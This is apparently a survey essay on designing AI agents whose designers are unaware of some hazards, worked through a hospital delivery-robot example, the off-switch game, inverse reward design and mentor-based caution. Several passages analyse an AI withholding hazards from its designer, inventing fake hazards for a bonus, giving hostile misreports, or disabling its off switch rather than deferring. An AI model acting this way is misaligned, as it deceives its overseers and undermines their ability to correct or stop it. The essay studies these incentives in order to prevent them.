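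Piermont assumes that a revelation never changes the value of a contract the decision maker could already describe. As in Maskin and Tirole's argument, the decision maker knows his average payoffs without knowing their causes. A designer is in a worse position if she wrongly believes that the short route is worth 10. Suppose there is no lift, and she promises to keep the short route unless the robot agrees to a change. If the robot then reveals the experiments, she learns about the damage, but her promise lets the robot veto every alternative, because nothing else gives it 10 points.

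The procedure can also fail if each side knows something the other doesn't, as when the designer knows about the experiments and the robot knows that the long route floods in winter. In Piermont's counterexample, the decision maker knows of an option worth 1 to him and 2 to the expert, and the expert knows of one worth 2 to him and 1 to her. If both reveal their options, an efficient rule has to choose one of them. Whoever contributed the chosen option gets 1, but would have got 2 by hiding it.

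Payments can overcome this difficulty. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), participants first report what they know, then see what others have raised and can add to their own reports. If exactly one participant is first to report everything in the combined reports, she receives a payment related to what she could lose by making the others aware. The result is the outcome with the highest total value given everything the participants collectively know. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) shows that this takes at most three stages.

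### When experts reveal everything, part or nothing

Without such a procedure, an expert reveals whatever improves her own terms. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who hasn't conceived of everything that could affect a contractor's costs. If she has overlooked only reasons for high costs, every contractor with those costs tells her about them, because otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. With three possible cost levels, the two cheaper kinds of contractor also want to tell her, because they look better once she knows a more expensive kind exists. With more than three, some of the cheaper contractors may prefer not to tell her, because she may then focus on expensive contractors and stop offering terms that suit cheap ones.

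If she has overlooked only reasons why costs might be low, nobody tells her. A robot that wanted more time for each delivery would have similar incentives. It would report every obstacle the designer had missed, but none of the shortcuts.

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, find that an expert may reveal extreme options and hide moderate ones. In their model, a principal decides which actions an agent may take, and the agent always prefers a somewhat higher action than she does. Suppose the action is the robot's speed, from 0 to 1. The robot's preferred speed depends on conditions and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the designer's is always 0.1 lower. If she knew every speed setting, she would let the robot choose freely up to 0.8. If she doesn't know of any setting near 0.8, the robot does best to reveal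 every setting except those between about 0.72 and 0.88. She then allows 0.88 as well as all speeds up to 0.72, because a limit of 0.72 would make the robot too slow when the corridors are empty. She would have forbidden 0.88 if she had known about 0.8.

In this example the robot reveals everything only if the designer already knows about 0.8. Auster and Pavoni also report that a survey of about 1,400 retail investors in Italy supports their predictions. Advisers offered less knowledgeable investors fewer products, and those investors perceived the products as more extreme.

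This assumes that the principal lists the actions she permits. If she lists only the actions she forbids, the agent has no reason to reveal anything, since whatever she hasn't heard of remains allowed. Reward functions often work like a list of forbidden actions. The hospital robot is allowed to use the corridor because nothing in its reward penalises it for spoiling experiments, and telling the designer could only lead her to add a penalty. If it needed her approval for each new route, it would at least have to tell her that the route existed.

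The principal can also let the agent propose new actions later, once it knows the conditions. Auster and Pavoni find that, for a given initial disclosure, this can help her because the agent reveals useful options when it needs them. But this option also gives the agent a reason to disclose less at the start. In the speed example, the designer benefits overall only if she already knows of a setting within about 0.12 of 0.8.

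In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021), disclosure also depends on how much the less informed party knows at the start. An expert knows of states of the world that an investor hasn't conceived of, and the two disagree by a fixed amount about which project is best in each state. If the range of states the investor is aware of is at least twice as wide as this disagreement, the expert reveals all the others. If it is narrower, he may reveal only some of them or none. A less aware investor tends to let the expert choose from more projects, which gives him a reason to leave her unaware. But in a variant where she permits a narrower set of projects, the expert reveals everything if the disagreement is small.

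The better-informed party may also write the contract. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) considers a firm owner who knows that a product might harm consumers and lead to a recall, and a manager who has never thought of this. If the owner stays silent, he can offer a contract that pays the manager the minimum after a recall, and the manager won't ask for compensation for that risk. Silence saves the owner more when a recall is likely. If he mentions the recall, he can tie the manager's pay to it, which is useful when a recall is strong evidence of how careful the manager has been. The owner therefore discloses events that are improbable but informative about effort. An AI system that drafted its own terms with the same incentives would leave out common hazards, which are often the ones its designer most needs to know about.

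But when several owners compete for the same manager, one of them can win him by disclosing something the others have left out. Auster finds an equilibrium in which all the owners disclose everything, and it is the only symmetric equilibrium if there are enough owners. A designer might copy this by rewarding each of several AI systems for reporting what the others missed. This would probably work less well with copies of one system, which would tend to miss the same things.

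### What people did in an experiment

Theory predicts that silence is more profitable when the other side is unaware. A buyer who knows that a product might have a defect can infer bad news from the seller's silence, but a buyer who has never thought of the defect draws no conclusion. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested this prediction with 804 participants in the United States and China.

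Sellers knew the quality of a good, which was either 2 or 3, and could be vague about it but couldn't lie. Buyers then chose to buy one to four units, and the seller earned 4 dollars for each. After 15 rounds, the goods also had one of two features, a or b. In some sessions both sides learned of this, while in others only the seller did and could decide whether to tell the buyer.

The important case was a good with quality 2 and feature a. The buyer's best choice was one unit, which gave him a payoff of 14, while two units gave him 8. But a buyer who hadn't heard of the features would expect two units to be best, with a payoff of 16. So the seller could expect to earn 8 dollars by not mentioning the feature, and 4 dollars if the buyer knew about it.

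When both sides knew about the features from the start, the seller's message and the buyer's choice fully reflected the bad news in 39 of 73 pairs. When the buyer was initially unaware, they did so in 18 of 66. The theory predicts this difference, but it arose for another reason. Of the 66 sellers with unaware buyers, 46 mentioned the feature, against their own interest, but only 18 of the 46 buyers they told then bought exactly one unit. Li and Schipper conclude that the news confused the buyers.

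Some sellers may have mentioned features because they misread the instructions. Sellers interviewed after an early set of sessions in China had apparently overlooked that buyers didn't know about the features. Li and Schipper made the instructions clearer for later sessions, but 20 of 32 sellers with unaware buyers still mentioned the feature.

The experiment shows that a designer can receive a disclosure and still make a poor decision. The buyers had a complete table of payoffs for the new feature, yet most chose badly. A designer who hears that the robot sometimes disturbs a laboratory has no such table, so she also has to find out how often it happens and decide how much it matters.

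### When the designer does not know what the agent wants

A designer who follows Piermont's procedure has to know how much the robot values each rule to predict which proposals it will accept. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic models of delegation assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. It treats the system's alignment and capability as uncertain, and analyzes when the system is aligned enough to be worth delegating to.

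A trained system may not even have consistent payoffs. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which studies personal AI agents that recommend products, doesn't assume that the agents have intentions or a utility function. It calls delegation adversarial if an agent recommends more expensive products on average to users whose data suggest that they are rich, whether or not users have forbidden this. A designer could test disclosure similarly, by putting hazards into a simulated hospital and comparing how often the robot reports them when reporting lowers its score and when it doesn't. A large difference would be a warning sign, whatever the cause. But the designer can only test hazards she already knows about, so she would have to assume that the robot treats the ones she doesn't know about the same way.

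The models also need terms both sides can rely on. An investor and a broker can enforce their agreement in court, but a robot can't hold its designer to a promise, and she may be able to change its reward at any time. Piermont notes that without a credible promise no mechanism can guarantee full revelation, and gives the example of a politician who would be unlikely to honour a scientific adviser's veto over draft laws. Making the promise credible would also be dangerous, because the robot could then veto attempts to correct it, and perhaps orders to stop.

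However, a designer sets the agent's payoffs and, unlike most employers, loses nothing by awarding more. The robot in the first example loses 0.4 points per trip by telling her about the experiments. Suppose it earns a bonus of 0.5 points on every trip after one of its reports leads her to change a rule. It now gets 10.1 by telling her and 10 by keeping quiet, and she gets her preferred rule, worth 9.6, without giving up a veto. She can write this bonus before she knows about the experiments, because it doesn't mention them.

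The bonus also rewards an agent for making up a convincing hazard. Piermont's expert can hide what she knows but can't pretend to know more, whereas a language model can easily describe a hazard that doesn't exist. The designer would have to check each report before paying, for example by visiting the laboratory. Francetich and Schipper make a similar point about a scheme by Herweg and Schmidt that rewards sellers for pointing out design flaws. The scheme works only if people can verify the flaws afterwards, and in practice they often disagree about them.

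In *Friend or Foe*, the designer doesn't know whether the AI wants to help or harm her, and she limits how many decisions it can influence. In the main example, treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 otherwise, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows from data that 30% of patients need treatment. She lets the AI use an attribute that singles out 10% of all patients and asks it how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. A helpful AI can raise her average payoff per patient by up to 0.1, and a hostile one can reduce it by up to 0.1. The hostile AI can't persuade her to treat the other 90%, because she would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, more than the 30% in her data.

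This check is weaker when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 40% need treatment and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, a hostile AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need it. This is consistent with the overall figure of 40%, but in the worst case nobody in that group needs treatment and she loses 0.6 per patient. *Friend or Foe* finds that when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of every group need treatment, she should let the AI use as much information as would help if she puts more weight on the best case, and none if she puts more weight on the worst. Between those limits, it can be best to let the AI use a little information.

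For reports she can't check, the hospital's designer could use the same idea and let the robot avoid the corridor on at most one trip in ten. If the reports are true, each of those trips is worth 6 instead of −20, and her average rises from 7 to 9.6. If the robot lies and avoids the corridor only when no experiment is running, each of those trips is worth 6 instead of 10, and her average falls to 6.6. She can gain 2.6 or lose 0.4, so allowing the detours is worthwhile unless she thinks the robot is more than about 87% likely to be lying.

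A limit on influence is useful even if she knows nothing about the robot's payoffs, but it addresses ambiguity, not unawareness. The designer in *Friend or Foe* chooses the attributes herself and is unsure only how they relate to the outcome. An AI that can comment only on her attributes cannot bring up a laboratory she has never heard of. The limit also protects her only against false reports, so a robot that reports nothing stays within it and keeps spoiling an experiment on one corridor trip in ten.

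## Acting cautiously in each case

If nobody tells the hospital robot about the experiments, it can still avoid ruining them if it has some other reason to stay out of the corridor. AI researchers call this conservatism, which means giving up some expected reward to avoid outcomes that might be bad in ways the agent can't rule out. Whether the robot has such a reason depends on what its model contains and how it handles uncertainty.

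### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward function with particular environments in mind, and it may be a poor guide in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants. Suppose she wrote and tested her reward in an older hospital that had no laboratory. Adding a penalty for spoiled experiments would not have changed the robot's trips there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't want one.

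The robot scores trips by their features, such as which route they take, and each candidate for the true reward is a list of weights w on those features. The probability of a candidate is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. φ̃ lists the average features of the trips that the written reward produced in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good those trips were according to w. A higher β means the robot considers the designer better at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so scoring all behaviour highly doesn't make a candidate more probable.

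Suppose she could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot by the short route and one that sends it by the long route, and she wrote the first. Candidate A values the short route at 10 and the long one at 6, while candidate B reverses these values. With β = 0.5, the exponential divided by Z is e<sup>5</sup> / (e<sup>5</sup> + e<sup>3</sup>), or about 0.88, for A and 0.12 for B. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, A now has a probability of 0.88.

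We can now add a weight c for each spoiled experiment. No trip in the old hospital spoiled an experiment, so c is always multiplied by zero. Candidates with c at −30, 0 and 30 explain her choice equally well, so they keep their prior odds.

If those three values are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive through the corridor as if experiments didn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is always equivalent to planning with the average candidate, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws a sample of candidates and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them. If three trips in ten spoil an experiment, the short route is worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 under the worst candidate, so the robot takes the long one. This is a case of risk because the inference produces a single distribution.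 The caution comes from the decision rule.

The rule also needs a point of comparison, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the engineers measure features so that the long route's are all zero, that route scores zero under every candidate, and the robot takes the short route only if it scores above zero under every candidate. Setting the short route's features to zero instead makes the robot favour the short route in the same way. In preliminary tests, comparing with the average features from training worked best, and this makes the robot fall back on something like its training behaviour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, still lists several options for this step, including the worst case for each state, the worst case for a whole trip, and comparison with a baseline.

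Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer forgets about lava, and her training map has none, but lava covers 5% of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally can drive through the lava. The cautious robot goes around it, because any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training.

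A harder version has no lava indicator. The robot observes 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depends on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the designer instead trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, and based the reward on its labels, every method did worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

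In the harder version, nobody had to name lava, but it had to affect the robot's observations in a way that some candidate reward could penalise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw only the colour of each square, for instance, probably no linear reward would fit. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes a prior over the true rewards that the robot can update at least approximately. The method therefore suits a designer who has forgotten something that her robot can represent. If the hospital robot's observations are the same whether or not an experiment is running, none of its candidate rewards can penalise spoiling one.

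### Guarding against the worst case in a set

Under ambiguity, the agent can follow the maxmin rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple learning agent that follows this rule. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and considers the worst case elsewhere.

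It also has its own rule for learning, because ambiguity-averse agents can otherwise abandon their plans halfway through. Each member of the set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan at

λ × (expected value under μ) + b.

When an observation rules out a possible future, the agent adds the value it expected from that future to the offset b. For example, if λ is 1 and a member gave that future a probability of 0.3 and a value of 10, the member's offset rises by 3. The agent therefore still judges its plan as a whole, including the parts that events have ruled out, and has no new reason to abandon the plan.

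In Aryal and colleagues' first test of this kind of uncertainty, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first gives 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step, perhaps because an opponent sets them. The maxmin agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 points per step instead of 0.3. It would do so even if the first arm had given more points for a long time, since an opponent could be setting a trap. An ordinary Bayesian agent might pick either arm, depending on its prior, although they note that a uniform prior also leads it to pick the second.

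The second test includes learning. One arm gives 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In a "risky" world, the 70% arm also sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The maxmin agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that start with a probability and always choose the arm with the highest expected value. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

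| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maxmin | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts at 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts at 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Maxmin | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that starts at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The maxmin agent avoids the disaster that a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior suffers, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times higher than that of a Bayesian with the right prior. The choice between them depends on how much the designer trusts her estimate of the danger and how bad the danger is.

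Aryal and colleagues motivate their agent by arguing that no practical set of hypotheses can contain a complete description of the real world. In both tests, however, the agent's set contains the true world, including the trap. Planning for the worst case in the set can't protect an agent from a trap that every hypothesis in the set omits. For example, the hospital robot could consider every probability from 0 to 1 that the corridor is blocked and still assign no penalty to ruining an experiment.

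Designers can also apply the maxmin rule to reward models trained on people's preferences. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites 2023 work by Thomas Coste and colleagues, who maximised the lowest score from several reward models and reported that such ensembles help reduce overoptimisation. In overoptimisation, a system's score keeps rising after the true quality of its behaviour has started to fall.

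An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models give a trip past sleeping patients scores of 9, 4 and −3. The robot uses the lowest score and stays away. But if all three models learned from comparisons that never involved a laboratory, they may all give a score of 10 to a trip that ruins an experiment, and the lowest score would also be 10.

This agreement can arise in a linear reward model. If a feature is zero in every training example, training by small corrections never changes its weight, so each model keeps the weight it started with. Models that start with weights near zero will all give the feature almost no weight, even though the training data contain no evidence about it. Under Inverse Reward Design, the same lack of evidence would be a reason to consider −30. Agreement within an ensemble may therefore reflect only a shared lack of evidence.

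Some later work uses human behaviour, instead of a set of candidate rewards, to limit what the agent does. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, a 2025 method by Michael Cohen and colleagues maximises reward while staying close to demonstrated human behaviour, and so avoids anything the human would never do. This kind of limit can rule out dangerous actions that nobody has described.

### Keeping options open

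People can also prepare for something they can't describe by keeping their options open. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) derives the subjective states discussed earlier from this preference. Suppose you choose a menu today for a dinner several months away.

In Kreps's formula, the value of a menu x is

the sum, over all states s, of max over b in x of U(b, s),

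where U(b, s) is how much you would like dish b in state s. Suppose there are two states. Steak is worth 2 in the first and 0 in the second, and salad is worth 0 and 2. Each dish alone gives a menu worth 2, while a menu with both is worth 4.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) treat states as a person's possible future tastes rather than events in the world. They apply this idea to someone who can imagine only that "something happens" and knows that this description is incomplete. She can still choose as if she had a complete list of the ways her preferences might turn out.

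Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any preference for larger menus also fits a person who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes, much like the maxmin agent. A wish for flexibility is therefore poor evidence of which kind of gap an agent faces. Later choices can be better evidence. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare the menus people choose with what they then pick from them, and identify when someone completely overlooked a taste she later turned out to have.

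For a robot, the same idea means avoiding actions that would prevent it from doing what the designer may later ask. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as a game in which the designer reveals the true objective only after a delay. They compare the robot to an Uber driver without a passenger, who may drive to a place within easy reach of many likely customers.

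Suppose old equipment in a storeroom blocks a shortcut. The robot can throw the equipment away and score 10 for today's delivery, or leave it and score 6 by the long route. Tomorrow the designer will ask either for another delivery through the shortcut or for the old equipment, with equal probability. Either task is worth 10 if the robot can do it. If the robot throws the equipment away today, its expected score over the two days is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. If it leaves the equipment, it can do either task tomorrow, since it can still clear the storeroom then, and its expected score is 6 + 10 = 16.

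Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy before the designer reveals her objective always balances these two quantities: the average reward until then and the average ability to pursue the true objective afterwards. If she has the same probability p of revealing it at every step, the robot can use ordinary planning methods with a new reward for each state:

(1 − p) × (average reward in the state) + p × (average of the best value achievable from it).

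As p approaches zero, she is unlikely ever to reveal anything, so keeping options open is worth less.

The averages require a probability distribution over possible objectives, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is also hard to specify. An earlier method, attainable utility preservation, gets around the problem by using a set of extra goals. The agent's reward for an action a is its ordinary reward minus

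λ × the average of |Q<sub>i</sub>(a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing)|.

Here Q<sub>i</sub>(a) is how well the agent could pursue extra goal i after taking action a, Q<sub>i</sub>(nothing) is how well it could pursue that goal after doing nothing, and λ is the strength of the penalty. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the extra goals can even be random. An agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will often stay able to pursue the right one.

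Turner and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to a goal, and in the other, a person paces across its path. They compared an agent with the penalty to an ordinary agent by measuring how well each would do if it received a new objective after ten steps. Across 1,000 random objectives, the agent with the penalty did better 78% of the time in the crate world but only 49% in the world with the pacing person. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

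They also tried an objective that rewards reaching the goal and penalises the side effect. On this objective, the agent with the penalty scored 472 points more than the ordinary agent in the crate world and 495 more in the other world. On the exact opposite objective, it scored only 2 and 20 points less, so it had lost little of its ability to pursue either objective.

Like a reward that refers to the full state, this method can protect something the designer never thought of, but only if the agent's model includes it. If the hospital robot's model leaves out experiments, no random goal can depend on them, so the laboratory corridor has the same penalty as any other corridor.

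The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. This is an advantage because, as Turner and colleagues warn, an agent that maximised its ability to pursue goals might stop people from correcting it. The off-switch game examines this problem more directly.

### Precaution based on past surprises

When the robot's model contains no experiments, the reason for caution has to come from outside the model's list of states. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, suggest that it can come from past surprises. In their model, people become aware of new possibilities over time and never lose awareness. Whenever someone discovers a new possibility, she can see that "there are possibilities I am unaware of" was true before, and she can't identify any earlier time when it was false. Her experience therefore supports the belief that it is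 still true.

Grant and Quiggin then distinguish between actions that people understand well through long experience and actions whose results may depend on something unknown. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks makes poorly understood actions look better than they are. They interpret the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental policy, as a way to offset this bias. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because every option, including inaction, has some risk. Grant and Quiggin's version avoids this problem if at least one option is well understood.

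The proposed rule has two forms. The Strong Form avoids behaviour that is open to unfavourable surprises. This can be too conservative, so the Modified Form allows such behaviour if there is a fallback that limits the damage.

The hospital robot could apply the Strong Form by keeping to the long route after several bad surprises in rarely used corridors. Under the Modified Form, it might use the short route if somebody there could stop it in time. If a surprise would be worth −20 without this fallback, then by the earlier formula for the value of surprise, the robot switches to the long route when the chance of a surprise, ξ, exceeds about 0.13. If the fallback limits the damage so that a surprise is worth −2, the short route is worth 10 − 12ξ, so the robot can use it until ξ reaches one third.

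Neither rule can look worthwhile to an agent that considers only the possibilities it knows. The unaware robot calculates that it loses 4 points on every trip by taking the long route, and only somebody who knows about the experiments can work out whether the detour is worth it. Grant and Quiggin suggest treating such a rule as advice from a fully aware adviser to somebody who can follow it but couldn't understand the full problem.

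The argument works only for an agent that has noticed surprises. A robot in a steady state scores 10 on every trip and has no surprises to learn from. Its designer may have better evidence, because she can look at the surprises that other robots caused in other hospitals.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can act cautiously without having been surprised before and without being given a list of dangers. True rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible for them to fall to −L, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying something new, a situation called the "golden handcuffs".

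The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Most of the time it picks the action with the highest expected value. It hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted AI system, in two situations:

- **For safety.** If its expected value, a weighted average of future rewards, falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
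- **For exploration.** At random times, and less often as time goes on, a mentor takes over for a while, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

To see why the agent avoids new things, consider an event that has never happened, such as the robot entering the laboratory corridor. One program in its prior generates exactly the world it has seen so far, but pays −L forever once this event occurs. Nothing in the robot's experience contradicts that program. If the program has probability q, the agent's expected value after the event is at most

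1 − (L + 1) × q,

even if everything else goes perfectly. With L at 100, a q of about 0.02 is enough to bring this down to −1.

The safety theorem makes this precise. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognise the event. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2<sup>K + C</sup>,

the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. Nobody has to say in advance what the event is or whether it is bad. If the mentors would never cause a particular catastrophe, and a short enough program can recognise it, then the agent will never cause it either.

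Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that caution doesn't make the agent permanently worse than its mentors. The agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor on only about T<sup>2/3</sup> of the first T steps (the proven exponent is slightly larger), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero as T grows.

However, the guarantee becomes useful only after a very large number of steps. The proof bounds the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls over T steps, and one term of that bound is 6(L + 1)<sup>2</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sum can never exceed T. With L at 100, this term is larger than T until T reaches about 2.3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful before then. The agent might learn much faster in practice. Each extra bit in the description of a danger doubles the L that the safety theorem requires, which roughly quadruples this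 term.

Exploration also declines slowly. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, mentors would still be exploring on about 19% of steps around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth.

### A very broad prior in place of unawareness

Ebtekar and Cohen describe their measure of novelty as an indicator of "unknown unknowns", but they also assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment. The regret bound depends directly on this assumption and gets worse as the true environment's prior probability falls. The safety theorem depends more on the breadth of the prior, which must include a world where disaster follows for every simple event.

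By Schipper's definition, this agent is aware of every event that a program could recognise from the agent's history, because it would pay something for a pair of tickets, one on the event and one against it. Its very broad prior lets it treat as risk what would otherwise be unawareness.

This is a reasonable model of an unaware designer. She can set L and choose mentors without having heard of the laboratory, and the agent will still be wary of events she has never imagined. But it is a poor model of an unaware agent, because it assumes the agent can already represent whatever its designer has missed.

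Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run their agent, and that an earlier version with a restricted prior would still be very slow. A practical version would have a limited set of hypotheses, so it would be cautious only about events that those hypotheses could distinguish. Aryal and colleagues' objection to ordinary Bayesian agents also applies here, because a world that contains the agent and other systems of similar complexity may not be in any prior the agent can use.

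The proof is still useful to people who build limited agents, because it shows that an agent can respond to an event's novelty without knowing whether the event is harmful. The hospital robot could do something similar by counting how often it has used each corridor and calling a person before it uses a new one.

### Good surprises and familiar harms

Caution about everything new also prevents good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. If its mentors have never achieved something that is simple to describe, the Golden Handcuffs agent can't be the first to achieve it, even if it would be an improvement. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

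This loss can easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose one new short corridor in fifty hides a danger that reduces its value from 10 to 1, and the alternative is always a long route worth 6. A ban on new corridors gains 5 points per trip where the corridor is dangerous and loses 4 in each of the other 49, for an average loss of 3.82 points. To justify the ban, the dangerous corridor would have to be at least 196 points worse than the long route. A general penalty on novelty therefore makes more sense as protection against catastrophes than against ordinary damage.

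Harm can also look familiar. Suppose the Golden Handcuffs robot hands over to a hospital porter before its first trip through the laboratory corridor. The porter has never heard of the experiments and drives it straight through, and the robot scores its usual reward. The safety theorem has a second part for repeated events, which allows the agent to cause the n-th occurrence itself only if

n × (log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1))<sup>2</sup> > L × 2<sup>−K − C</sup>.

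If the right-hand side is 100, the robot may enter the corridor on its own from the tenth trip onwards. By then the corridor is no longer novel, and the robot has no reason to distinguish trips that ruin experiments from trips that don't.

Inverse Reward Design can do worse than miss a familiar harm, because it can mistake damage the designer overlooked for damage she accepted. Suppose the training hospital did have a laboratory, the robot's model included the experiments, and three in ten corridor trips spoiled one without the designer noticing. The method assumes that her reward produced behaviour she liked in training. With β at 0.5 and the same two rewards to choose from, the exponential divided by Z is still 0.88 for a candidate with c at 0. For a candidate with c at −30, the short route is worth 1 and the long one 6, so the figure is only 0.08. If the two candidates started out equally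 likely, the probability that she cares about the experiments falls from one half to about 0.08.

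## When an agent has reason to defer

The hospital robot could defer to a person about whether to use the corridor by announcing its plan and leaving the person free to stop it. Deferring means the robot has to accept the person's decision, whereas a robot that only asks a question still decides for itself after it hears the answer.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when an agent benefits from deferring. Its robot maximises a person's utility but doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to her. She knows, but can't write her utility down as a formula. The robot can act at once (for example, by disabling its off switch first), switch itself off, or wait while she decides whether to let it act or switch it off.

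For the hospital robot, being stopped means taking the long route, so we can measure the short route against that. A harmless trip is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points more than the long route. A trip that ruins an experiment is worth −20 − 6 = −26. Suppose one trip in ten would ruin an experiment, and the laboratory's manager always knows which one. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 26 = 1
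- taking the long route: 0
- deferring: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6

Deferring beats acting by 2.6 points because the manager stops the trips that would cost 26.

The result is general. If U is the value of an action compared with being stopped, a person who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is on average at least as good as always acting or never acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Even a robot that is 99% sure the trip is harmless gains 0.26 points by waiting.

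The gain from waiting depends on the person's decision being connected to U. If a faulty switch stopped half of all trips at random, waiting would be worth only 0.5. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it treats being stopped as evidence that its plan was bad.

### The same choice under ambiguity and unawareness

Under ambiguity, the robot knows only that the probability of ruining an experiment is between 0.05 and 0.30. In the worst case, acting is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 26 = −5 and deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A robot that follows the maxmin rule therefore defers.

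An unaware robot is sure that the short route is worth 4 points. It expects the manager to allow every trip, so it also expects 4 points from waiting.

| How the robot treats the experiment | Acting | Long route | Deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: probability 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Ambiguity: 0.05 to 0.30, maxmin rule | −5 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Unawareness | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

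These gains equal the value of a correct answer to a question, because a reliable answer and a reliable veto lead to the same trips.

The unaware robot now won't defer if waiting lowers its score even slightly. If telling the manager takes 0.1 points off its score, it expects 3.9 from waiting and 4 from going ahead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves more generally that if sending messages carries any penalty, an agent with no uncertainty about a person's utility never defers, even to someone who never makes a mistake. As with asking questions, the unaware robot may still have the most to gain from deferring.

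The ambiguity case is less secure than the table suggests. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that agents with sets of probabilities sometimes turn down free information, and such an agent might have no reason to consult anybody. This can't happen if the person is always right and her decision is final, because waiting then turns out at least as well as the alternatives in every state, but it can happen if she might be wrong. Suppose the robot knows only that she makes the wrong decision on somewhere between 0% and 30% of trips. The worst case for deferring is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 26 = −0.38, so the robot takes the long route without consulting her, which in this example still keeps the laboratory safe.

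### When people make mistakes

If the manager makes the wrong decision with probability ε, deferring is worth

3.6 × (1 − ε) − 2.6 × ε = 3.6 − 6.2ε.

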